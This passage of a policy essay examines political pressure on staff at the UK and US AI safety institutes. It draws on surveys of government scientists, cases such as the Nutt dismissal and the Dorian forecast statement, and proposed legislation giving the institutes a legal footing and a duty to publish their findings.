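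Irving's and Krueger's new jobs gave them an interest in what they argued. Irving had co-founded Resolution, a non-profit that studies how to align superintelligence. A short forecast makes its research seem urgent, and a slowdown would give it more time. He also argued that AI companies neglect theoretical research, which Resolution plans to do. These interests are a reason to check his arguments, but he had been making similar ones for years, and he advised company researchers to consider working for governments as well as non-profits. Krueger's interest is more direct, since Evitable exists to promote the policy he recommends. Government employment creates interests too. Irving's 2024 article ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs, which gave him a reason not to complain about clearance in it.

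People who leave may also differ from those who stay. Krueger left partly because he wanted to speak in public, so his later outspokenness reflects his disposition as well as the end of his restrictions. Irving left for family reasons rather than to campaign, so any change in what he said afterwards is much easier to attribute to leaving.

Jade Leung, by contrast, stayed in government. She took a large pay cut to leave OpenAI for the institute in October 2023. In 2024 she told TIME that decisions about AI should rest with a public body "genuinely representing people". That is a fairly ambitious recommendation, but it supports the existence of the institute she worked for. By September 2025 she had become the prime minister's AI adviser, according to Transformer. Officials can evidently express some policy views in public and still be promoted, provided those views are compatible with the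 government's.

### How much a few careers can show

Irving's case is good evidence that government employment limited what one senior scientist said about probability and dates, but it does not show how common such limits are. He told The Cognitive Revolution that UK AISI had about 250 staff in March 2026. Most have never given a long interview about the end of the world, and many work on subjects where such a forecast would be irrelevant.

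Prominent former staff are also a poor sample. Journalists and podcasters seek out former officials with striking opinions, and they get more policy advice by asking when the world should slow down than by asking how a test works. Rajkumar wrote on leaving that he would continue to advance global progress in AI, a statement that attracts much less attention than a prediction of extinction. The best-known leavers may therefore make the change in what staff say after government service look larger than it usually is.

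The American evidence is even weaker. Kelly's farewell is too short to compare with earlier forecasts, and Christiano has not left. The administration replaced Collin Burns within days, so he had no real period in office to compare. Irving's experience may not apply to CAISI, whose staff work under different speech rules.

A better test would be to ask many current and former staff the same questions, including some who left for reasons unrelated to their work. Researchers could compare the staff's forecasts with those of similar people who never joined the government, and repeat the survey a year later to allow for progress in AI. A survey of British officials at work would have to leave out questions about policy.

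## Political pressure on other government scientists

No survey about political pressure seems to exist for either AI institute, but a union and a campaign group have surveyed thousands of government scientists in other fields. In Canada in 2013, about a quarter of those who replied said they had been asked to leave out or change technical information for non-scientific reasons. At the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 2018, almost a third said they had avoided the topic of climate change, or the phrase itself, without being told to. Most of the scientists surveyed did not reply, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for government scientists as a whole.

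### The Canadian survey of 2013

In November 2007 Environment Canada, the environment ministry, began to route all its scientists' media interviews through communications staff. Other departments copied the policy, and journalists reported several cases of scientists who could not discuss their own published papers. The Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada (PIPSC), the union that represents most of these scientists, hired the polling firm Environics to find out how common the problem was. In June 2013 Environics invited 15,398 members to take part online, and 4,069 (26%) did. PIPSC's *The Big Chill* (2013) gives the results:

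| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Can you speak freely to the media about your work? | 90% no |
| In the past five years, has management or public relations staff stopped you answering a question from the public or media? | 37% yes |
| How often has anyone asked you, for non-scientific reasons, to exclude or alter technical information or conclusions in a government document? | 24% often or sometimes, 19% rarely |
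| If a departmental decision could harm the public, could you say so publicly without fear of censure or retaliation? | 86% no |
| Do you know of cases where your department withheld information and so left a misleading impression? | 48% yes |

The 90% figure is weaker evidence of political interference than it looks, because few civil servants anywhere can speak freely to the media. UK AISI's researchers also need clearance to do so, and most of them might give the same answer even if no minister had ever interfered.

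The question about altering documents is more useful, though it was about requests, not orders, and did not cover whether the scientists complied. It also included requests from businesses, campaigners and other agencies. Counting only requests from managers and political staff, the share was 19%. But a quarter of respondents said the question did not apply to them, and 57% of the rest had received such a request at least rarely.

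The survey did not measure self-censorship directly. The 86% who expected trouble if they spoke out had a reason to stay silent, but some may have spoken out anyway, and most had probably never had to make that decision.

After Justin Trudeau's Liberals won power in 2015, Trudeau told the new science minister to ensure that government scientists could speak freely about their work, according to PIPSC's *Defrosting Public Science*. When the union repeated its survey in 2017, 53% of respondents still felt unable to speak freely to the media. The union sponsored both surveys, so its sponsorship cannot easily explain the fall since the first one, but its members may have answered more generously about a government they preferred.

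### American scientists under two presidents

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, has surveyed US federal scientists since the George W. Bush administration. For its 2018 survey it worked with Iowa State University, which emailed 63,248 people at 16 agencies and received 4,211 usable replies (6.7%). *A Survey of Federal Scientists* (Larson and Connor, 2018) reports response rates ranging from 2% at the Census Bureau to 19% at the US Geological Survey. The survey did not cover NIST, but it did cover two other Commerce Department agencies, the Census Bureau and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the weather service.

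This survey did ask about self-censorship. It asked respondents whether they agreed that they had avoided working on climate change or using the phrase, "though I was not explicitly told to avoid them". *Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration* (Goldman, Carter and colleagues, 2020) reports that 31% agreed at the EPA, 26% at three agencies of the Interior Department, 16% at NOAA and 5% at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

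Explicit requests were about as common. Grist's *3 charts show the dismal state of science under Trump* reports that 35% of EPA respondents in the same survey said someone had asked them to omit the phrase "climate change". A search for written instructions at the EPA would therefore have missed much of the avoidance. The same could be true of the AI institutes, where outsiders know of a few instructions about wording but have no measure of what staff avoid unprompted.

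A broader question asked whether anyone had asked or told scientists to omit words from their work because the words were politically contentious. The group repeated it in 2022, when it invited more than 46,000 scientists at six agencies. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Getting Science Back on Track* (2023) compares the shares who agreed:

| Agency | 2018, under Trump | 2022, under Biden |
|---|---|---|
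| EPA | 37% | 31% |
| CDC | 30% | 36% |
| Fish and Wildlife Service | 29% | 25% |
| Department of Agriculture | 23% | 15% |
| NOAA | 16% | 21% |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 14% | 25% |

The share of respondents reporting requests to avoid contentious words rose at three agencies and fell at three. Yet the same advocacy group counted 206 "attacks on science" in Trump's first four years and only 19 in Barack Obama's eight, and respondents in 2022 were much happier with their agencies than those in 2018. Such requests therefore seem to be fairly ordinary in federal science under both parties. Respondents were not asked who made the requests or which words were involved, so some may have come from cautious career managers. NIST's removal of "AI safety" from its partners' agreement in 2025 is unusual mainly because it was public.

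Fear of retaliation changed more. The share of EPA respondents who disagreed that they could voice concerns without fearing retaliation rose from 24% in 2015 to 44% in 2018, while at the FDA it fell from 36% in 2006 to 22% in 2018. Several FDA scientists praised their commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, whom Trump had appointed. If an agency's leader matters this much, an average for all federal scientists is a poor guide to CAISI, which has had several leaders in a single year.

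### How far the figures can be trusted

The minimum share of scientists affected can be calculated by assuming that nobody was affected except those who reported it. At the EPA, 124 of the 14,856 eligible people on the mailing list reported censoring themselves on climate change, so the minimum is just under 1%. In Canada, the 24% of respondents who often or sometimes received requests to alter documents were about 980 people, or 6% of those invited. The true shares are probably higher, but the surveys cannot establish by how much. PIPSC's margin of error of 1.6 percentage points does not resolve this, because it accounts for chance in drawing a sample but not for differences between people who reply and people who don't.

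Those differences could bias the results in either direction. Scientists with a grievance have more reason to spend 20 minutes on a questionnaire, which would exaggerate the problem, while frightened scientists have a reason to ignore it, which would hide some of the problem. Goldman and colleagues knew of officials at the EPA, NOAA and the Fish and Wildlife Service who had told some staff not to take part in 2018. Others refused because their agencies prohibited unapproved surveys or because they suspected the email was a scam. The EPA's rate of 3% also looks worse than it was, because the agency did not supply job titles and the mailing list included many people who were not scientists.

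Both sponsors also had an interest in the results. PIPSC negotiates with the government on its members' behalf, and it called muzzling "undemocratic, unprofessional and unnecessary" in its report. The Union of Concerned Scientists campaigns for stronger protection of federal science. Scientists who share a sponsor's views may be more likely to reply, and both questionnaires relied heavily on agree-or-disagree statements, which people tend to agree with. Goldman and colleagues, two of whom worked for the advocacy group, wrote that their results were not representative of federal scientists.

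The 2022 survey probably had an even lower response rate than the 2018 one. Its published percentages and counts imply that about 1,650 people answered a typical question, less than 4% of those invited.

Two kinds of result are still fairly reliable despite these problems. The counts are minimums, so at least 607 scientists at the EPA, Interior, NOAA and the CDC said in 2018 that they had avoided the subject of climate change without being told to. Large differences between agencies in the same survey are also hard to attribute to the sponsor, because all the agencies had the same one.

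A survey of the AI institutes would also draw few replies. About 17 of UK AISI's roughly 250 staff would respond at the 2018 American rate, and about 65 would at the Canadian rate. CAISI might yield only a handful of replies, and a manager could probably guess who had written each one.

### David Nutt and the drugs council

David Nutt, a professor of psychopharmacology, chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, an expert body that advises the British government. In February 2009 the home secretary, Jacqui Smith, made him apologise for comparing the risks of taking ecstasy with those of riding a horse. That July he gave a lecture in which he said cannabis created only a "relatively small risk" of psychotic illness and criticised the government for treating alcohol and tobacco separately from illegal drugs. He had discussed the lecture with the Home Office beforehand, according to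 *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal* (Corbyn, 2009).

An edited version became public in October, and Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, dismissed Nutt within days. Johnson wrote in his letter that he could not have "public confusion between scientific advice and policy" (quoted in Corbyn, 2009, *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary*). He later added that Nutt could not both advise the government and campaign against its policy. Nutt answered that advice and policy overlap, and that ministers devalue scientists' contribution if they exclude scientists from debate where the two meet.

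Johnson's argument has little force against the statement about cannabis and psychosis, which was a finding. It is stronger against Nutt's remark that people who wanted a lower classification for ecstasy had "won the intellectual argument", which came close to a recommendation. But advising on drug classification was the council's job, so Nutt's offence was mainly that he kept arguing in public after ministers had rejected the advice.

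Two council members resigned in protest in the first week, and the science minister, Lord Drayson, reportedly wrote to No. 10 that he was "appalled". The Conservative opposition said Johnson should have acted sooner. Nutt did not get the post back.

The UK government published its *Principles of scientific advice to government* in March 2010. The principles say that independent advisers may publish their research, talk to the media and communicate their advice publicly, even when it seems inconsistent with government policy, subject to normal confidentiality. They also say that ministers should not criticise or reject advice before it is published. A Commons committee had wanted the principles to become part of the Ministerial Code, which sets standards for ministers, according to the UK Parliament's *Report on independent scientific advice to government* (2009).

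Eminent academics objected to a clause telling advisers and government not to "undermine mutual trust", because a minister could use it to justify another dismissal like Nutt's. Corbyn (2010) reported in *Don’t undermine mutual trust, scientific advisers told* that Drayson kept the clause but dropped a line asking them to work towards "a shared position".

These principles expressly exclude civil servants, so they do not cover UK AISI's employees. They may well cover outside scientists who advise the institute, such as Yoshua Bengio. If so, an advisory board member could publicly contradict ministers about the risks of AI, while the researchers who ran the tests could not.

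### The 2019 hurricane forecast

On 1 September 2019, as Hurricane Dorian approached the United States, Trump tweeted that Alabama was among the states likely to be hit harder than expected. About 20 minutes later the National Weather Service office in Birmingham, Alabama, tweeted that the state would "NOT see any impacts from Dorian". The forecasters later said they had been answering calls from worried residents and had not known about Trump's tweet. Dorian missed Alabama. On 4 September Trump displayed an official forecast map on which someone had extended the storm's path into the state with a black marker.

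The acting White House chief of staff, Mick Mulvaney, then told the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, that the president wanted a correction or an explanation. Ross's staff worked on a statement with NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, and its communications director, Julie Kay Roberts. NOAA issued it unsigned on 6 September. The statement criticised the Birmingham office for speaking "in absolute terms" that did not match the probabilities in the best available forecasts.

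The criticism had a small basis in fact, because earlier forecasts had given parts of Alabama a slight chance of strong winds. The statement used that uncertainty to disown a forecast that was correct in every way that mattered to the public. An estimate of catastrophic risk from AI would be much easier to attack in this way, because it is far more uncertain. The weather also proved the Birmingham forecasters right within days, whereas a researcher who predicts a loss of control in the 2030s could wait years to be proved right.

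NOAA's scientific-integrity process partly worked. The agency's acting chief scientist, Craig McLean, called for an investigation, and NOAA commissioned one from the National Academy of Public Administration, an independent body chartered by Congress. The academy concluded in 2020 that Jacobs and Roberts had violated the integrity policy. The Commerce Department's inspector general separately found that the department had required NOAA to issue a statement that did not serve NOAA's interests.

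Neither official was punished. Jacobs stayed in charge until the end of Trump's first term, and in 2025 Trump nominated him to lead NOAA again and the Senate confirmed him. In July of that year, before his confirmation, the agency placed two officials who had worked on the investigation on leave, for reasons it said were unrelated. The Commerce Department has since rewritten its integrity rules, but a CAISI researcher could still reasonably conclude that a complaint may be upheld and change little.

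The surveys showed no sign of the coming dispute. In 2018, 79% of the NOAA scientists who gave an opinion said their agency followed its integrity policy, and NOAA respondents trusted their leaders more than EPA respondents trusted theirs.

### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is a charity whose staff are not civil servants. It gets much of its money from the government, including £100 million over five years from 2024. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, who had renamed UK AISI five months earlier, wrote to the Turing's chair, Doug Gurr. Kyle wanted defence and national security to become the core of the Turing's work and suggested that it needed leaders with suitable experience. He also said the government could review its longer-term funding in 2026.

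The institute agreed to do more defence work. In August some of its staff complained to the Charity Commission that the institute might collapse if ministers withdrew its funding. Its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation in September. Kyle's letter was probably not the only cause, because Innes had already cut jobs and projects, and more than 90 staff had signed a letter in late 2024 saying they lacked confidence in the leadership.

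Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute who did not work on defence had reason to fear for their projects, whatever their findings, although Kyle did not ask the institute to change or hide a result. A government that pays for research can fairly ask for research it needs, and the war in Ukraine had made defence more urgent. But the institute's legal separation from government gave it little protection while it depended on government money. Ministers have more direct control over UK AISI, since they can set its priorities without threatening its budget.

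### American public health since 2025

The broadest recent evidence comes from #DefendResearch, a campaign against government censorship of research, which worked with the consultancy Research Consulting to study public health under the second Trump administration. The consultancy's report, *From anecdote to evidence* (2026), draws on 244 scholarly and news sources dated January 2025 to June 2026, from which the team took more than 4,200 extracts describing interference. The team used AI for much of the analysis, with human checks and two rounds of expert review (Meadows, 2026).

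The consultants sorted the incidents into three levels:

- Across the research system, officials removed, altered or stopped collecting data. About 360 federal data collections lost their questions on gender identity and sexual orientation.
- Within institutions, officials used funding as a lever. The National Institutes of Health disrupted more than 5,776 grants worth $14.7 billion.
- For individuals, officials controlled what scientists could say. The Department of Veterans Affairs ordered its scientists not to publish or speak publicly without clearance from political appointees.

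*Documenting the Trump administration assault on public health research* (Salmon, 2026) found relatively few cases of managers dismissing or disciplining staff for objecting. Restrictions on speech and research topics were more common, and many organisations changed their programmes before anyone told them to. The paper also found that researchers were using less language about diversity, which it interprets as self-censorship. Some of that decline could instead reflect cancelled projects or direct instructions.

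Many of the interventions were reversed, but only about a third of the reversals were straightforward restorations. Some health data tools, for instance, returned with a notice that the agency planned to remove them again.

The study cannot show how common interference was, because its sources describe only incidents that somebody noticed and thought worth reporting. Several extracts can concern the same event, and agencies where nothing happened do not appear in it. The #DefendResearch campaign had also reached a conclusion before the research was finished, telling donors on its fundraising page that the incidents formed "an intentional pattern" that the study would expose. The study is therefore more useful as a catalogue of methods than as evidence of anyone's intentions.

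### What carries over to the AI institutes

The closest parallel is that NOAA and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, both answer to the commerce secretary, so CAISI is under the same chain of command that produced the hurricane statement. The Canadian scientists and UK AISI's researchers work for ministers in a parliamentary system, where a new government can change the rules on speaking to the media without passing a law.

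Like other government scientists, staff at the AI safety institutes also rely on clearance. In Canada, one scientist complained that approval for interviews took days, and another that journalists who faced such delays phoned a less reliable source outside government. A similar delay could do more harm at UK AISI, because new AI models replace old ones every few months and a department could make a test result irrelevant by approving it slowly.

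Many of the scientists in the surveys had long careers in one agency and few other employers who needed their skills, whereas many of UK AISI's specialists joined on short contracts. One Canadian respondent could compare the 2007 media policy with 20 years of earlier practice, but UK AISI is too new for such a comparison. If its unhappiest specialists leave first for well-paid jobs in industry, a survey of the remaining staff will make the institute look freer from political pressure than it is.

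The largest difference between these cases and the AI institutes' work is that the institutes' work involves company secrets. Anyone could look up the hurricane forecasts in 2019, and other scientists could check Nutt's claims about cannabis against published studies, so the public could judge both disputes for itself. Outsiders cannot repeat a test on an unreleased model that a company has shared in confidence, so they might never find out if a department softened the result.

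Confidentiality would also make the survey answers harder to interpret. A tester asked to remove a company's trade secrets from a paper could truthfully report a request to exclude technical information "for non-scientific reasons", even if no politician was involved. A useful questionnaire for UK AISI or CAISI would have to ask who made each request and what reason they gave.

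## Proposals to give the institutes a legal footing of their own

As of early December 2026, neither institute had a law of its own. Members of Congress proposed several bills in 2026 that would write CAISI into law, and British ministers promised in January 2025 to do the same for UK AISI.

The American bills would make the centre harder to abolish but would do much less to protect a researcher whose results are unwelcome. The two most detailed plans would let the commerce secretary choose and dismiss the centre's director, and neither would require the centre to publish its own tests of AI models.

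### The AI Security and Innovation Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced this bill on 18 June 2026 with one Democrat, Valerie Foushee, and three other Republicans, according to the record of the U.S. House of Representatives. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 later that month. The bill then seems to have stalled. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

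As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST. The commerce secretary would appoint the director through an under secretary. The bill sets no term of office or grounds for dismissal, so the secretary could remove a director as quickly as Commerce replaced Collin Burns.

The director would have to publish the centre's standards and guidelines, after consulting AI developers. A separate clause, headed "optional publication", lets the director release evaluations of models "as the Director determines appropriate". Researchers would gain a little from this, because the decision would legally belong to the head of their own centre. A White House official who wanted to stop a report would have to persuade the director, but a director who refused could lose the job.

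Companies would get a firmer veto, because the centre could not publish information a company had shared with it unless the company agreed. No government could use that information to regulate the company. It is unclear whether test results would count as shared information. If the centre measured how often an unreleased model helped with cyber attacks, the developer could argue that the result revealed something it had supplied in confidence.

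The bill would also require the secretary to report each year to two congressional committees on new AI capabilities that could affect national or economic security, including those the director considers plausible in the coming years. This would give researchers a legal reason to write down such forecasts, although the secretary's office could soften them before Congress saw them.

The bill authorises $20 million a year for five years, twice the centre's current appropriation but about a quarter of UK AISI's budget. Obernolte withdrew an amendment that would have raised the figure to $100 million. Transformer reported that a House rule barred the committee from exceeding a ceiling set by appropriators. The committee added research on interpretability and on AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves, both relevant to loss of control.

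Obernolte's main argument for a law is continuity. At a hearing reported by MeriTalk, he called it "unhealthy" for every new administration to create a new agency. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, also supported establishing the centre in law, so the administration may not expect a law to loosen its control.

### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already circulated a more ambitious plan. Their House discussion draft of 2 June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would take the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The secretary would again appoint the director, who would have no protection against dismissal.

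The draft would require large AI developers to hire outside auditors licensed by the centre. The centre would have to publish periodic reports summarising the auditors' combined findings, with whatever redactions the director thought necessary to protect trade secrets, national security and public safety. An order to stop those reports altogether would therefore be unlawful. But the duty would not cover the centre's own evaluations, so CAISI researchers would gain no new right to publish their test results.

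The draft would give recommendations a firmer legal basis than findings. When audits revealed a problem, the director would have to send Congress, the president and other agencies recommendations for any laws or regulations that might be needed. These would not have to be public. The director, not the secretary, would also send Congress the annual report. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, so loss of control would become part of the centre's legal remit.

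The centre would get $100 million a year for three years, plus fees from the auditors and from developers with revenue above $500 million. It could spend the fees without an appropriation from Congress, which would protect it somewhat from a hostile administration, but it would be taking money from companies whose models it tests. The section expires after three years. The draft also protects whistleblowers, but the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes this as a rule for AI companies, so it would not cover the centre's own staff.

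The draft failed to advance for a different reason: it would have overridden state laws on AI development. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for advanced AI, but thought this provision made it harmful on balance.

### The frontier-AI bills of late 2026

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which did not mention CAISI. It gave most of the work to a new under secretary for AI security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the Senate confirms every other under secretary at Commerce, and that the bill gave the new office no budget or hiring powers. In November Trahan released a revised version that left room for stronger state laws. *Policy can still work on short timelines*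 (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision also extended the bill to catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself.

By 4 December the bill had two rivals. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator, had introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. House members Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, had published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and then drafted the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

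Of these proposals, the SAFE AI Act would most change the work of CAISI's staff. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gained new abilities, and the commerce secretary could block a release. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start.

Evaluators with such powers would have less need to persuade the public, because their findings could lead directly to a decision. They would also see more company secrets. An administration would have more reason to control them, since one test result could delay a product worth billions of dollars. A regulator inside Commerce would still answer to a member of the president's cabinet unless Congress passed specific protections for its leaders and reports.

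### The British pledge

In January 2025 the British government told the Commons science committee that it would put the institute on a "statutory footing", according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The stated purpose, quoted by the law firm Wiggin, was to strengthen the institute's role in voluntary work with AI developers and in international coordination. Ministers did not mention making it independent of them. An Act of Parliament can place a body either under ministers' direction or outside it, so the pledge did not imply that researchers would be freer to publish.

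The pledge was part of a wider plan to place binding requirements on the few companies developing the most powerful AI. After the institute was renamed, ministers' answers became vaguer. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the technology secretary planned to give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems. When a peer asked about binding functions that October, Baroness Lloyd described the institute's commitment to scientific research. There was also little public pressure for the change. Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (2025) lists 15 signatures on a petition calling for it.

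By late 2026 the government had not produced a bill. Business Quarter reported in December that a parliamentary committee had called for one in September, but that Andy Burnham had indicated international principles should come first. The government still chooses the institute's directors, funds its work and clears its papers, and no statute requires the institute to publish any results.

### Two bodies with a duty to publish

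The UK Statistics Authority oversees official statistics and the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which produces figures on jobs, prices and population. Parliament created the authority through the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 and gave it the objective of safeguarding both the production and the publication of official statistics. Its staff are civil servants under the same Code as UK AISI's researchers, but they do not need a minister's approval to report that unemployment has risen. Under the authority's code of practice, senior statisticians decide what to release and when. They announce the dates of regular releases in advance, so the public would see if a minister delayed an awkward figure.

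The authority can also correct ministers publicly. In 2017 its chair, David Norgrove, rebuked the foreign secretary, Boris Johnson, for a "clear misuse of official statistics" about payments to the European Union.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American plane crashes and other transport accidents. It began inside the Transportation Department, but Congress separated the two in 1974 because the board might have to criticise the department. The president nominates its five members, no more than three of whom can belong to one party, and the Senate confirms them. By law the board must report publicly on each accident it investigates. It makes safety recommendations but cannot enforce them. The transportation secretary must answer those addressed to the department within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal.

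| | AI Security and Innovation Act, as introduced | Great American AI Act draft | UK Statistics Authority | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the leaders? | Commerce secretary | Commerce secretary | The Crown, on ministers' advice; MPs question the candidate for chair | President, with Senate approval |
| Who can remove them? | Commerce secretary, for any reason | Commerce secretary, for any reason | The Crown, on grounds such as unfitness | President, for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance |
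| Who can block a report? | Director, or a company whose information it contains | Same | Senior statisticians control releases | The board controls its reports |
| Is publication a duty? | Only for standards and guidelines | For guidelines and summaries of outside audits | Yes, for official statistics | Yes, for accidents it investigates |
| Who sets the budget? | Congress | Congress, plus fees | Treasury and Parliament | Congress, which also sees the board's own request |

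Legal protection against dismissal has become doubtful in the US. In May 2025 Trump removed Alvin Brown, the NTSB's vice-chair, who sued. The same month the Supreme Court let Trump keep members of two other boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals under similar laws. A single director would be especially hard to protect, because in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) the Court struck down a limit on removing the sole head of a powerful regulator. A CAISI director who only tested models and published results might have a better case for protection than one who could restrict what companies build.

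A duty to publish does not depend on the director's tenure in the same way, because it also binds the next director. An institute can have such a duty while remaining part of a department. ABC News compared CAISI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, an agency within the Transportation Department that crash-tests cars and publishes the data.

### Independence and accountability

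Supporters of a law expect it to protect the centre from politics and help it recruit. Transformer made both arguments for the AI Security and Innovation Act. The claim about recruitment is plausible, because few specialists would leave a secure job for an office that the next president might close. The centre has also lost important staff. The LessWrong post on the FRONTIER Act listed Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, among the recent departures. But a law that expires in five years offers limited security, and the bill allows only 15 appointments outside the normal rules on hiring and pay.

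Whether a legal footing would insulate an institute from political direction depends on the specific clauses. Making the centre permanent would protect its staff against its abolition, but a researcher whose report is awaiting a manager's response also needs a deadline and a right to an answer. Formal independence may achieve little without secure funding, as the Alan Turing Institute found when ministers threatened to review its funding.

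Opponents can fairly ask who would hold the experts to account, since voters cannot remove a tester and an alarming report could move markets or push a government towards a costly law. Independent bodies also make mistakes. The ONS is legally independent, but in October 2023 it suspended its usual employment estimates because too few people were answering its labour survey. Still, an institute can be accountable without a minister approving each result. Legislators can question the director, auditors can check the spending, and outside scientists can examine the methods where security allows. Ministers could still set the institute's broad priorities.

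Distance from ministers may reduce UK AISI's influence, and many of its findings are useful only if someone in government acts on them quickly. It now sits in the same office as the prime minister's staff. The NTSB's example suggests that a separate body can still have influence if officials have to respond to it, although a plane crash draws attention that a simulated attack does not. Congress could also combine independence with access. Both of Obernolte's plans would let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council and take part in White House discussions of AI policy.

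Secrecy is the hardest problem for the comparison. An AI institute would have to withhold some results, whereas unemployment figures do not help anyone build a weapon and a crash is usually public before the investigation starts. But a law that let the director or a minister withhold anything "sensitive" could leave the present position unchanged. The NTSB's rules on trade secrets offer a partial answer. To protect health and safety, the board can disclose a secret to the public after giving the company notice and, if there is time, a chance to comment. Under the AI bills, the company could refuse disclosure. A stricter rule might drive developers away from voluntary testing, so it would probably work only if testing were compulsory.

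### Protecting findings but not recommendations

A law could give the institutes' scientists control over findings and leave policy to ministers. Britain does something similar with economic forecasts. The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 requires the Office for Budget Responsibility to publish forecasts of the economy and public finances at least twice a year. The office has complete discretion over how it does so, but it may not consider the effects of policies other than the government's. It can report that ministers will miss their borrowing target, but it cannot tell them to raise taxes.

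Such a law might require UK AISI to publish its main findings on a model within 30 days of the model's release. The researcher in the earlier example could then report, without waiting for ministers to agree, that the model took control of 12 of 40 networks. The institute could leave out details that would help attackers, but it would have to disclose that it had done so and explain why to a parliamentary committee with security clearance. It would still need ministers' approval to call for a pause in AI development.

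The researcher's 10% estimate of a global catastrophe by 2040 would be harder to protect in law. The OBR's forecasts rest on long records of tax and spending, and anyone can check within a few years how accurate they were, but no such record exists for catastrophes caused by AI. Parliament could still protect shorter-term forecasts that events will test, such as when models will complete a certain kind of cyber attack unaided. For the 2040 estimate, it could let named scientists publish a range with their reasoning, so that readers don't mistake it for a measurement or for government policy.

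Protection for findings would also be incomplete if politicians could choose which models are assessed or reported on. Nearly all of CAISI's published assessments have been of Chinese models. The AI Security and Innovation Act would require evaluations of American and foreign systems, but since publication is optional, the centre could test both and report only on the Chinese ones. To prevent this, a duty to publish would have to cover every model above a stated level of ability, wherever its developer was based.

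Ministers could try much of this without an Act. They could announce a publication timetable for UK AISI and give its chief scientist the final decision on findings, much as the statistics code does for statisticians inside ministries. The commerce secretary could issue a similar order for CAISI. Either arrangement could begin within weeks, but a successor could cancel it as quickly.
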